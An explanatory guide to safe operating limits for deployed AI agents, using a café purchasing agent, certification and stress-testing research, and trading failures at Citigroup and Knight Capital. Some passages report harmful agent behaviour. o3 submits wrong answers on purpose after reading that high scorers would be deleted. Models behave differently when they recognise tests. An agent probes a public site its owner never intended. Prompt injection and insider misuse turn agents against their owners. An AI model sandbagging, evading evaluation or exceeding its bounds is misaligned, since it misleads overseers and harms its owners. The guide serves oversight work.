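# How to set safe operating limits for deployed AI agents

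## What an operating limit is and how one is set

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions through tools, orders or machinery, with limited human involvement in each step. Organisations use agents to buy stock, renew prescriptions, drive taxis and change live software. An operating limit is a stated bound on what an agent may do, the conditions it may work in, how fast it may act, its total exposure (the money or risk outstanding at any one time) or what it may do without approval. An agent's operating envelope is the full set of limits within which an organisation authorises it to work.

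### One purchasing agent

One example is an agent that orders supplies for a chain of twelve cafés. It reads stock counts and till records, works out what each café needs and sends orders to wholesalers. The figures below are invented.

| Kind of limit | The café agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Place, change and cancel orders for 300 listed products from 15 approved wholesalers |
| Conditions of use | Stock count less than 24 hours old; price within 10% of the last price paid; otherwise the order goes to the buyer |
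| Maximum order | $2,000 |
| Maximum rate | 20 orders an hour |
| Total exposure | $20,000 of orders placed and not yet delivered |
| Decisions that need approval | Any order above $1,000; the first order of any product; goods the wholesaler will not take back |
| Duration | 90 days, then a fresh authorisation |

No single limit is enough. Suppose a faulty feed reports every shelf empty at six on Friday evening and nobody checks until eight on Monday morning. The agent could place 20 orders an hour at $1,000 each while staying within the size and rate limits and needing no approval. Over 62 hours, those orders would total $1.24 million. The exposure limit would stop the agent after at most 20 orders, within the first hour.

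The list of permitted actions guards against a different failure, in which an attacker gains the agent's permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Its owners check those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of them, and can alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. An attacker who compromised the café agent in the same way could order up to $20,000 of unwanted coffee, but could not redirect a payment.

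Nobody can list every action an agent should avoid. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore sorts actions into permitted, prohibited and unspecified, and bars the agent from taking consequential actions that are unspecified. This means the café chain only has to write down what it allows.

### Ability, permission and acceptance of risk

*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether and how to deploy an agent, gives a fuller definition. Its "Agent Operating Envelope" specifies which actions are permitted, which are prohibited and which approvals are required, within a stated scope of accounts, data, tools and counterparties. It also sets operational limits, the duration of the mandate, the resources the agent may use, and the conditions for escalating or for withdrawing the agent's authority altogether.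 The envelope applies to a deployment rather than a model, because the same language model can power both an assistant that only reads records and an agent that changes them.

Cuneo and colleagues require three things before deployment: evidence that the technology can do the work within its bounds, permission under law, contract and the organisation's own policy, and a decision by an accountable person to accept the remaining risk. Meeting one requirement does not establish the others. The café agent may be able to order wine even though the chain's licence or supply contract requires a named employee to do so. Even if the agent is able and the contract allows it, an accountable person still has to accept the risk of a $20,000 mistake. In a few fields, including algorithmic trading in the European Union, the law requires certain limits.

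Cuneo and colleagues apply their method to a fictional bank that wants an assistant to explain bills and arrange payments. The bank's existing payment service is adequate, but nobody has shown that the assistant can use it safely, so the bank authorises only engineering and evaluation. If the assistant later qualifies, it may retrieve information and prepare payments freely, but the client approves every payment. Cuneo and colleagues have not tested whether their method leads to better decisions in real organisations. Separating the three conditions is still useful, because organisations easily mistake a successful demonstration for an authorisation.

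### Aircraft and automated vehicles

The word "envelope" comes from aviation, where a flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and structural loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out how manufacturers of large aeroplanes must derive these limits. Under *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations* and the paragraphs that follow it, pilots may not deliberately exceed the maximum operating speed except on authorised test or training flights. The manufacturer must set that speed no higher than the design cruising speed, and far enough below the design dive speed that accidentally reaching the dive speed is highly improbable. The manufacturer calculates a minimum for the gap between the maximum operating speed and the dive speed, and flight tests can increase it.

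Two other features of these rules carry over to AI agents. First, the permitted extremes for variables such as temperature, altitude and runway slope are the values at which the manufacturer has shown compliance. The temperature limit stays at the highest value shown, even if the aeroplane might fly well in hotter air. Second, the rules treat people as part of the system by requiring the manufacturer to establish a minimum crew, taking account of each member's workload.

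Makers of automated vehicles use a related idea, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a driving system is specifically designed to work, including geography, time of day, weather and traffic. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes this definition from the engineering society SAE. ASAM, a standards body for the vehicle industry, contrasts a low-speed shuttle on fixed urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists with a motorway system that works only on a four-lane divided road in dry conditions.

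The analogy with aircraft is imperfect. Engineers can calculate the loads on an airframe past a certain speed, but an agent built on a language model may handle a thousand orders well and then misread an ordinary one, with no measured quantity near an extreme. Many of the agent's limits therefore restrict the damage from bad behaviour, since they cannot mark the point where it begins.

### Limits, instructions and permissions

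A model usually follows an instruction in its prompt, such as "never spend more than $2,000", but it may misread the instruction, lose track of it in a long task or encounter a contrary instruction hidden in a supplier's email. An ordering system that rejects any order above $2,000 enforces the limit however the model interprets its prompt. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) therefore advises organisations to prefer deterministic controls, such as using access controls to block an agent from calling a tool instead of telling it not to.

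In his home laboratory, Andrew Buchanan, a security architect at Lloyds Banking Group, asked an agent to map the weak points of a deliberately insecure web application. He meant the copy on his own isolated network, but the agent probed the public version on the internet. The episode shows that a competent agent can pursue its stated goal in a place its owner never intended. Buchanan fixed the problem by confining the agent to the laboratory's range of network addresses. He does not report trying a clearer instruction first, so we can't tell how well one would have worked.

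Permissions that are too wide can also let an agent do harm even when its instructions are sensible. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an agent that installs software patches can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both tasks.

A hard limit is enforced by something outside the agent, and neither the agent nor its immediate user can override it. A soft limit is a lower threshold that triggers a warning and that an authorised person can override. The café chain might have the system warn the buyer when outstanding orders reach $15,000 and refuse new orders at $20,000. Not everyone uses the terms this way. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) uses "hard" for any control that blocks an action or forces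 an escalation, and "soft" for controls that call for judgement in context, sometimes by another language model. Some risks need that judgement, because no fixed rule can identify a harmful or misleading message. Judgement detects such messages imperfectly, so Cuneo and colleagues want important prohibitions enforced, where feasible, without relying on the agent's interpretation.

### Where the numbers come from

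Design-time analysis means working out hazards and limits before release, from specifications, models, simulations and expert judgement. Dayos, a software company whose case IMDA describes, scored each type of IT support ticket before its agent went live by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent then handled password resets and similar requests, which made up 60% of tickets, without an engineer's review, while people continued to handle production deployments and security changes. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* describes another technique, in which testers push a system towards and past the edge of its intended conditions and record where performance drops. The difficulty with design-time analysis is covering every situation a system may meet. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt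 and colleagues, 2026) reports an industry panel's view that nobody can list every scenario in advance for machines in open environments. Proposals to certify agents against a formal envelope, such as *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), face the same difficulty.

Observing an agent in use can reveal some of what the analysts missed. The most cautious way to do this is shadow mode, in which the agent works on real cases but its outputs have no effect. The café agent, for example, could draft orders for eight weeks while the buyer placed the real ones. Some differences between their orders would be the agent's errors, and others would reveal habits nobody had written down, such as doubling the milk before a street festival. Shadow mode cannot show how wholesalers respond to the agent's orders, because they never receive them. After release, an absence of incidents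 is informative only if the monitoring could have revealed failures, as Cuneo and colleagues point out. A short trial is also likely to miss tail outcomes, the rare results far worse than the average. If one order in a hundred went badly wrong, independently of the others, a run of 300 clean orders would still occur about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300).

A load test runs the whole system, including the people who support it, at or above the highest volume its owners expect. Suppose the café agent handles 40 orders worth $10,000 in total on an ordinary day, two of which need approval, and three times as many on the day before a public holiday. The exposure limit would block a third of the holiday orders by value. If the wholesalers have also just raised prices by 12%, all 120 orders break the price condition, and the buyer needs six hours to review them at three minutes each. A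 test of the software alone would find neither problem. Load tests should also include failures. In the fictional bank, a payment that times out after the bank has committed it must trigger a check of the records, because a simple retry might pay the bill twice.

Staged deployment releases an agent in steps. Each step widens the agent's scope or reduces supervision, and goes ahead only if evidence from the previous step supports it. IMDA suggests controlling the steps by who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. Test pilots have long worked this way. In March 2026, NASA (2026) was preparing for the second flight of the X-59, an experimental supersonic aircraft. It planned to fly the aircraft faster and higher over the following months while validating safety and performance, a process called "envelope expansion". The aircraft made its 25th flight on 21 August,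 and NASA (2026) was using the data from each flight to check its models and predictions. An agent can also move back a step if the evidence calls for it. Cuneo and colleagues allow a protective response to narrow or suspend an agent's activity, but require a new decision before any expansion.

### Escalation and fallback

Escalation passes a decision from the agent to a person when a stated condition is met. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a compact rule. The agent escalates if any one of three things holds:

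- p < τ, where p is the estimated probability of success and τ the confidence threshold;
- the action is on a list of irreversible actions;
- cost > B, where B is the autonomous spending limit.

Software outside the agent can check the cost and the list. The probability is harder to check, because if the estimate comes from the agent, the software won't catch a confident mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that developers typically train language models to produce answers that people rate highly, which does not teach a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds triggers for novelty and for gradual drift over a long task. The café agent's rule about first orders of a product is a crude novelty trigger that any database can enforce.

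A single confidence threshold also applies the same standard to buying a box of napkins and buying a new espresso machine. In *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), an agent acts freely inside its envelope, asks at the boundary, and escalates or abstains outside it. The required probability that an action is properly authorised never falls as severity rises, so the napkins might need 90% and the machine 99.9%. The Australian agency and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary.

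A fallback is the simpler, more cautious way of working that takes over when the agent reaches a limit. The agencies recommend stopping and calling a human reviewer as the default in uncertain situations. They also recommend designs that keep part of the service running when some functions fail. If the café agent stops on Friday, for example, twelve cafés have no milk on Saturday. A better fallback repeats last week's standing order for perishables and holds everything else for the buyer. The fallback must also cover times when no reviewer is available. IMDA advises denying an action by default when nobody can be reached to approve it, which is safe only if the cafés can manage without that action until somebody answers.

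### Too tight and too loose

A loose limit can be expensive, as in the $1.24 million weekend, but a tight one gets in the way of useful work every day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how narrowing an agent's scope makes it easier to control but less useful. For example, if the café agent may never order an unlisted product, it cannot replace a brand of oat milk that has sold out.

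Tight limits also take up reviewers' attention. Suppose 10 of the agent's 200 weekly orders exceed $1,000 and 100 exceed $200. Lowering the approval threshold from $1,000 to $200 then raises the buyer's reviewing time from half an hour a week to five hours. EASA's aviation rules address a similar problem by requiring a recommended speed for rough air, normally at least 35 knots below the maximum operating speed, so that ordinary gusts do not set off the overspeed warning too often.

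Simple arithmetic helps set the threshold. Suppose one order in 200 is wrong, a wrong order wastes its whole value, the buyer catches 80% of the errors they review, and each review costs $4 in time and delay. Reviewing an order of value V then saves 0.005 × 0.8 × V on average, which exceeds $4 once V is above $1,000. If the longer queue tires the buyer so that they catch only 40% of errors, the break-even value doubles to $2,000, and the large orders that most need careful review get less of it. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take, since few changes and quick answers may mean that they are approving by reflex. A good agent would also produce a low rejection rate, so slipping a few deliberately wrong orders into the queue would help show whether reviewers are still checking.

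The calculation uses averages and assumes that errors are independent. It would not have caught the Friday feed that showed every shelf as empty at once, because each order looked reasonable and stayed at the threshold. The exposure limit has to cover that case, and it depends on how much the chain can afford to lose before somebody notices.

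## Limits worked out before release, and the cases they miss

The café chain could try to set all its limits before the agent places its first order. In 2026 researchers published several methods for doing this. One tests an agent against a formal account of an industry's rules, another searches for the conditions that would cost the agent's owner the most, and another calculates how much human review an agent needs to reach a reliability target. All of these methods improve on a checklist but still miss some cases.

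### Certifying an agent against written rules

In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Thanh Luong Tuan of Golden Gate University and Abhijit Sanyal of Novartis define an agent's envelope as a tuple, an ordered list with five parts:

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

Π is the set of permitted actions, Σ the subjects the agent may reason about, Φ the safety properties that must always hold, Γ the regulations that bind its decisions and Λ its level of autonomy. In the paper's example, an agent that helps a US financial company comply with money-laundering law may flag suspicious activity, file reports and escalate cases, but it may not approve loans or make trades. One safety property is that it never tells a customer about a suspicious-activity report. A run stays inside the envelope only if every step meets all five conditions.

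The autonomy level has four settings. At L0 the agent suggests actions and a person approves each one. At L1 it proposes a plan and a person approves the plan. At L2 it acts within its bounds and escalates when its confidence falls below a threshold. At L3 it acts alone and reports afterwards. Each step up requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark.

The scenarios come from an ontology, a formal description of an industry's concepts, roles, regulations and performance measures. The method produces at least two scenarios for each regulation, one in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should catch a violation. If the rule contains a number, the method adds cases just above and just below it. For the US rule on reporting cash transactions over $10,000, the agent would face one transaction slightly under that amount and one slightly over. The method then adds calculations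 for each performance measure and attacks on each permitted action, such as a request to skip a compliance check.

The resulting certificate records the envelope and scenarios in which one version of an agent was tested, along with its results. It also contains a verdict, a date and a cryptographic signature covering the agent's code, model version and ontology version. A pass rate of 95% or more earns approval. Between 80% and 95%, an authorised person must decide, and below 80% the system blocks deployment. This overall pass mark doesn't ensure that an agent meets safety properties that must always hold. An agent could fail every scenario about disclosing suspicious-activity reports and still earn approval if those scenarios made up less than 5% of the suite.

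Tuan and Sanyal compared four ways of having a language model write the scenarios, across three US industries and two Vietnamese ones. Scenarios written from the ontology covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around invented types of user. A prompt naming only the agent's role and industry reached 41%, and a prompt with loose passages of the ontology's text reached 45%. Neither of these two results differed significantly from the full ontology's, so the study does not establish that the formal structure helps.

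The researchers' design requires 95% coverage, or 119 of the 125 requirements, but the best method covered only about 60. No agent in the pilot earned approval. The experiment's setup may explain part of the shortfall, because each suite had only 30 scenarios for 25 requirements, and the researchers withheld 30% of the ontology's rules to avoid testing the method on its own source. They also planted 25 faults in the agents. The ontology's scenarios covered more regulations than the others but were no better at detecting these faults.

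The study has other limitations. The same Claude model wrote the scenarios and judged them, although the advantage over invented users remained when two other models wrote the scenarios. One researcher designed both the ontology and the checklist of requirements, and Tuan founded the company that develops the platform. The 95% and 80% thresholds are illustrative, and nobody has compared them with rates of real incidents.

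### Searching for the worst plausible conditions

Regulations say little about what happens to an agent in a bad week. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, propose a stress test from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics. They treat safety as a game between a planner, who chooses the agent's decision rule, and an imagined adversary, who chooses the conditions:

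min over θ of max over P in 𝒫(P₀) of E[C(θ, x)], with x drawn from P

θ is the decision rule, including its limits, x is the set of conditions the agent meets, and C is the resulting cost. P₀ is the distribution of x estimated from past data, and 𝒫(P₀) is the set of alternative distributions the planner considers plausible. For each rule, the adversary picks the alternative with the highest average cost. The planner then picks the rule with the lowest worst-case average.

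Suppose the café chain is choosing between three exposure limits. On an ordinary day the chain needs $10,000 of orders, which all three limits allow. On a public holiday it needs $30,000, and every dollar of orders the limit blocks costs 60 cents in lost sales. When the stock feed fails, the agent orders up to its limit and 40% of the goods spoil.

| Exposure limit | Cost on an ordinary day | Cost on a holiday | Cost of a failed feed |
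|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $4,000 |
| $20,000 | $0 | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| $30,000 | $0 | $0 | $12,000 |

On ordinary days, the chain has no reason to prefer any of the limits. If the adversary can make every day as bad as it likes, the $20,000 limit is best, because its worst daily cost is $8,000 rather than $12,000. But suppose the chain's records justify at most ten such holidays and one failed feed a year. The worst annual costs are then $124,000, $68,000 and $12,000, and the $30,000 limit is best. The choice of limit therefore depends on what the planner considers plausible.

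Much of the protocol therefore concerns that judgement. It has six steps:

1. Define the constraints that must never break and the loss to keep small.
2. Identify plausible kinds of change, such as a surge in demand or a run of late deliveries.
3. Choose a mathematical measure of how far conditions may move from the expected ones.
4. Set the size of that movement using past periods of stress.
5. Adjust the balance between caution and ordinary performance, and report normal and worst-case results together.
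6. Connect alarms in live operation to breaches of the worst-case bound.

For the café chain, the sixth step might mean setting off an alarm when a failed feed costs more than $12,000, because the analysis had ruled out such a loss. The fourth step is the weakest, because a planner can't predict the size of an unprecedented shock from past stress. The paper is conceptual. It works through an inventory example but does not compare the protocol with simpler stress tests in real operations.

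Dai and colleagues accept that every autonomous system will meet conditions outside those it was validated for, and they want the response settled in advance. In their scheme, crossing a threshold narrows the agent's permitted actions, repeated crossings switch it to a more conservative rule, and sustained high risk requires a person to authorise each commitment.

### Qualifying an agent together with its reviewers

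Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, evaluate an agent and its human reviewers as one system. Their test case is the auditing of past medical care. An agent reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It also states its confidence. The system accepts answers at or above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. Its overall reliability is:

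R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

In this formula, c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the clinician resolves correctly.

The researchers ran 16 agent systems on 750 cases. For each system, they used half the cases to find the threshold that required the least review while beating the reliability target by five percentage points. They then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability reached the target. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds chosen with the five-point margin passed this second test, compared with only 46% of those chosen without it.

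Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify at a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6% because its stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to review and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it failed because its lower bound was 72.5%, below the target.

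No clinician reviewed these escalated cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, and their method also assumes the delay and cost of review when these haven't been measured. About 27 percentage points of Sonnet 5's estimated 85.6% reliability came from the assumed reviews. The researchers also calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still qualify, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Luna would therefore fail if reviewers were right 88% of the time.

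Assuming a fixed 90% is also generous because the agent escalates the cases it finds difficult, which reviewers may find difficult too. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a review of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A hospital could measure the figure instead of assuming it by giving its clinicians escalated cases with known answers, at the pace and volume it expects in practice.

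A 76% target allows nearly one audit in four to be wrong, and raising it leaves little for the agent to do alone. At 85%, every system sent more than 90% of its cases to people. The basic method also counts harmless and dangerous errors equally, although a user can add a separate limit on severe losses.

### Conditions nobody listed

Analysts can only test conditions they have thought of or can derive from their data and models. A regulation missing from the ontology will be missing from every scenario the ontology produces. Even a complete set of regulations may leave out an ordinary technical detail. At a Vietnamese bank, Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent in shadow mode to screen new customers. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches on a United Nations sanctions list. Simulated tests later flagged the cause, a faulty name-conversion rule that dropped Vietnamese accents.

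Longer lists of uses help, but they can't cover every case. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) identifies 52 possible uses of agents in finance and treats the list as open. It proposes that an agent should recognise when a request or situation falls outside its assessed domain, and then halt, refuse or escalate. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives this job to a separate monitor, which moves the agent to a safe state when it leaves its certified domain. One of its examples is a robot that can cross a crowded hospital corridor but must not do so at certain hours.

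A clock can enforce the corridor rule. Neither answer helps much when an unlisted condition looks normal. For example, a name without accents still looks like a name, and zero is a valid stock count.

A hard limit is a better reply because it can bound harm from a cause nobody foresaw. The café's $20,000 exposure limit, for example, applies whatever caused the orders. Dai and colleagues argue that financial markets became resilient through risk limits, monitoring and circuit breakers (automatic trading halts) rather than cleverer algorithms.

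However, a hard limit restricts only the quantity it measures. If the café agent replaces oat milk with almond milk and nobody changes the allergen labels, a $40 order could put a customer in hospital. Harm can also build up from steps that are each acceptable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, warns that blocking unsafe single actions may still leave the whole task unsafe. For example, the café agent could cancel and reorder the same stock every day, paying a fee each time, without raising its outstanding total. To prevent this, someone at the café chain would have to think of limiting cancellations too.

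### More combinations than anyone can test

Ten conditions with five possible values each produce 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Tuan and Sanyal's proposed test system runs ten scenarios at a time and by default allows each up to a minute, so testing every combination could take 678 days. Even then, one run of each would not be conclusive, because a language model may respond differently to the same input.

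To catch failures that depend on only two conditions, testers need to cover only pairs of values, which takes far fewer scenarios than testing every full combination. Ten conditions with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 in total. A single scenario covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen scenarios can cover them all. Electricity planners use a related method for sequences of failures. Dai and colleagues describe how planners simulate one failure, allow the prescribed corrections, and then simulate a second.

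Testing conditions in pairs misses failures that need three. The café buyer might cope with a holiday rush during a price rise, or with either one while short of staff, but not with all three together. Covering every set of three values would take at least 125 scenarios, which is still manageable, but the number grows with each condition added to the set.

The minimax approach avoids this growth by searching for the most damaging conditions instead of trying to cover them all. Dai and colleagues suggest using generative models to vary conditions continuously, steering towards those in which the chosen decision rule performs worst. Such a search could find a dangerous combination of seven conditions without trying millions of harmless ones. It is limited to the simulated world and the changes its designers allow, and failing to find a disaster does not prove that there isn't one.

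### Systems that react to one another

Many tests keep the agent's surroundings fixed while it acts. After release, wholesalers may raise prices in response to the agent's orders, and café managers may learn to split large requests to avoid review. Ordering agents that each behave sensibly can still cause large swings in a supply chain, and a vehicle fleet can overload its support staff if many vehicles request help at once.

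READY simplifies its clinical test by bringing in reviewers only after the agent has finished, so the researchers can try many thresholds on the same recorded runs. If a clinician could interrupt during a run, the agent's later steps would change, and the researchers would have to run or simulate each review policy separately.

Certifying each agent separately does not certify the group. Tuan and Sanyal explain that the classical way to combine such guarantees assumes predictable components, whereas a language model may respond differently to identical messages. One alternative is to combine probabilities. If each of ten agents stays within its envelope at least 99% of the time, all ten do so at least 90% of the time, even when their failures are related. But the 99% figure applies only in conditions like those of the original test, and each agent now operates alongside nine others.

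Tuan and Sanyal also suggest confining the group to the overlap between its members' envelopes. This could be far too tight, because an agent that may only place orders and one that may only pay invoices have no permitted action in common. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* takes a more practical approach to testing. Its combined domain includes every agent's own domain and the messages, delegated tasks and credentials that pass between them.

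The best response is to simulate all the agents together with their users and reviewers, and to limit what they can do to one another. The simulation will be only as accurate as its imitation of people. But a limit of three changes per order would stop a purchasing agent and a wholesaler's sales agent from revising the same order all night, even if the simulation hadn't predicted that loop.

### Changes after release

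Any analysis applies to a particular model in a particular setting, and both will change. According to Chatrath and colleagues, an organisation that changes its reliability target or its estimate of review costs can recalculate the policy from recorded runs. If it changes the definition of a correct answer, it can rescore the old runs, provided the records are detailed enough. A material change to the agent, its tools or the mix of cases requires new runs and a new qualification. Tuan and Sanyal similarly want certificates to expire after a set period, and to lapse immediately when the code, model or ontology changes.

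These rules deal well with changes the owner makes or knows about. But if a wholesaler starts selling milk in crates of twelve instead of six under the same product number, the agent's code, model and ontology haven't changed, so its certificate remains valid while it orders twice as much milk as the cafés need. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in agents that learn only from recorded data, which may behave unpredictably when their surroundings differ even slightly from those records.

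Monitoring after release can catch some of the cases these limits miss. Dai and colleagues recommend control charts, a tool from manufacturing that raises an alarm when a measurement leaves its usual range. A chart of milk ordered per cup sold would flag the new crates within days. Someone still has to choose what to chart and where to set the alarm threshold, weighing missed problems against false alarms and reviewers' time. Chatrath and colleagues also consider monitoring important, but leave the design of triggers for requalification to future work.

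### Models that recognise a test

Testing before release is reliable only if an agent behaves in use as it did in the test, and language models can often tell the two apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in each of six models, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. It scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, correctly identified tests 80% of the time in work by the UK AI Security Institute, compared with 72% for its predecessor.

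When a model recognises a test, *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains, it may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it can tell that nothing in the simulation has real consequences. It may also hide what it can do. IAPS describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test containing a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then submitted ones that earned a failing score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

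However, a model may recognise a test without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues, who compared how readily 25 models comply with requests when they think their answers are being observed and when they don't. The difference exceeded 1% in only five models. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' remarks about being in a test have little effect on what they do. Given this evidence, it would be unreasonable to dismiss every pre-release test, but a buyer can't assume that its own model is among the 20 with a difference of 1% or less. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

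Models are also more sensitive to safety tests than to tests of ability. The café chain therefore has more reason to trust a measured error rate on routine orders than a test of whether the agent refuses to help a dishonest manager.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can sometimes correct for its ability to recognize tests. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't do this. It can run the agent in shadow mode on real cases, which removes many of the clues that it is being tested, although an agent that remembers past orders might notice that none of them arrive. The company can also rely on hard limits, which hold even if the agent behaves well only in tests.

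## Trading: the 2022 Citigroup order and the limits EU law requires

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets, the bank's London-based securities firm, meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly entered an order for $444 billion. Hard limits blocked more than half of the order, but the firm still sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount, before the trader noticed. A conventional algorithm executed the order, and no AI agent was involved.

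Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the firm, and each published a detailed account of that morning in its *Final Notice* (2024).

### How the order got through

A client had asked Citigroup to sell futures on a world share index. The trader decided to sell a basket of European shares to offset part of the resulting risk. The order system had separate boxes for the basket's value and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created orders in 349 stocks with a total value of $444 billion.

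The trader did check the size, using a field that multiplies the number of units by the index price. The price feed for that field was down, so the software substituted a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true total.

At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of them visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 from hard limits. The rest came from soft limits, and the trader could override all of these at once or cancel the whole basket. One soft limit covered baskets worth more than $100 million, but its warning was at the bottom of the list and showed only that the system lacked the market data to value the basket. A safer design would refuse any order whose value it can't calculate.

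The trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling through them. A final window then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The habit of clicking through predated the 2022 order. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader said that the same window appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody checked whether traders' overrides of soft limits were appropriate.

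The FCA's figures show what happened to the 349 orders:

| Outcome | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled by hard limits in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still able to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before cancellation | Parts of 283 orders | $1.4 billion |

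The hard limits were $2 billion and 200 million shares, applied to each stock separately. The intended basket would have averaged about $166,000 per stock, so the $2 billion limit was about 12,000 times the size of a typical order in it. Even the mistaken basket averaged only $1.3 billion per stock, and most of its orders passed.

The trading system then split each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, in proportion to the usual pattern of trading. This slow schedule probably did as much as any limit to contain the loss, because it gave people time to react.

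### How it stopped

The people monitoring trades for errors did not stop this one. The team that normally monitored the firm's own trades was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48. Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, that desk received 284 alerts about orders worth more than $25 million each, and nobody there escalated them. When European share prices fell, the desk called other trading teams and looked through news reports for a cause.

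A separate risk team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake after opening a risk report at 09:07. They expected the desk to hold a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose. The report instead showed an $800 million position that would lose if shares rose, and it was growing quickly. The trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, after several attempts.

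An index of European shares excluding the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling.

A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have stopped every order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none until eleven days after the error, when the firm set one at $4 billion. The firm also cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million, and blocked any order in this system for more than 95% of a stock's normal daily trading volume. A mistaken basket of $3.9 billion, spread evenly over 349 stocks, would still pass both value limits, because each order would be worth only about $11 million. The warnings and their design therefore still matter.

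Knight Capital, an American broker, lost far more in 2012, over $460 million, without anyone mistyping an order. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the cause was an incomplete software rollout. A technician copied new code to seven of eight servers and nobody checked the eighth, where new orders activated a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had originally stopped trading when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter it relied on and never retested the function. On 1 August 2012, the server turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which spread the fault to them. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares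 collected, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Citigroup had hard limits that were too loose and did not catch the total, but Knight had no effective limit on its total exposure.

### The controls EU law requires

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, sets the hard limits that EU law requires of firms trading by algorithm. The UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU, and in August 2025 its conduct regulator published a review of how trading firms comply, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys.

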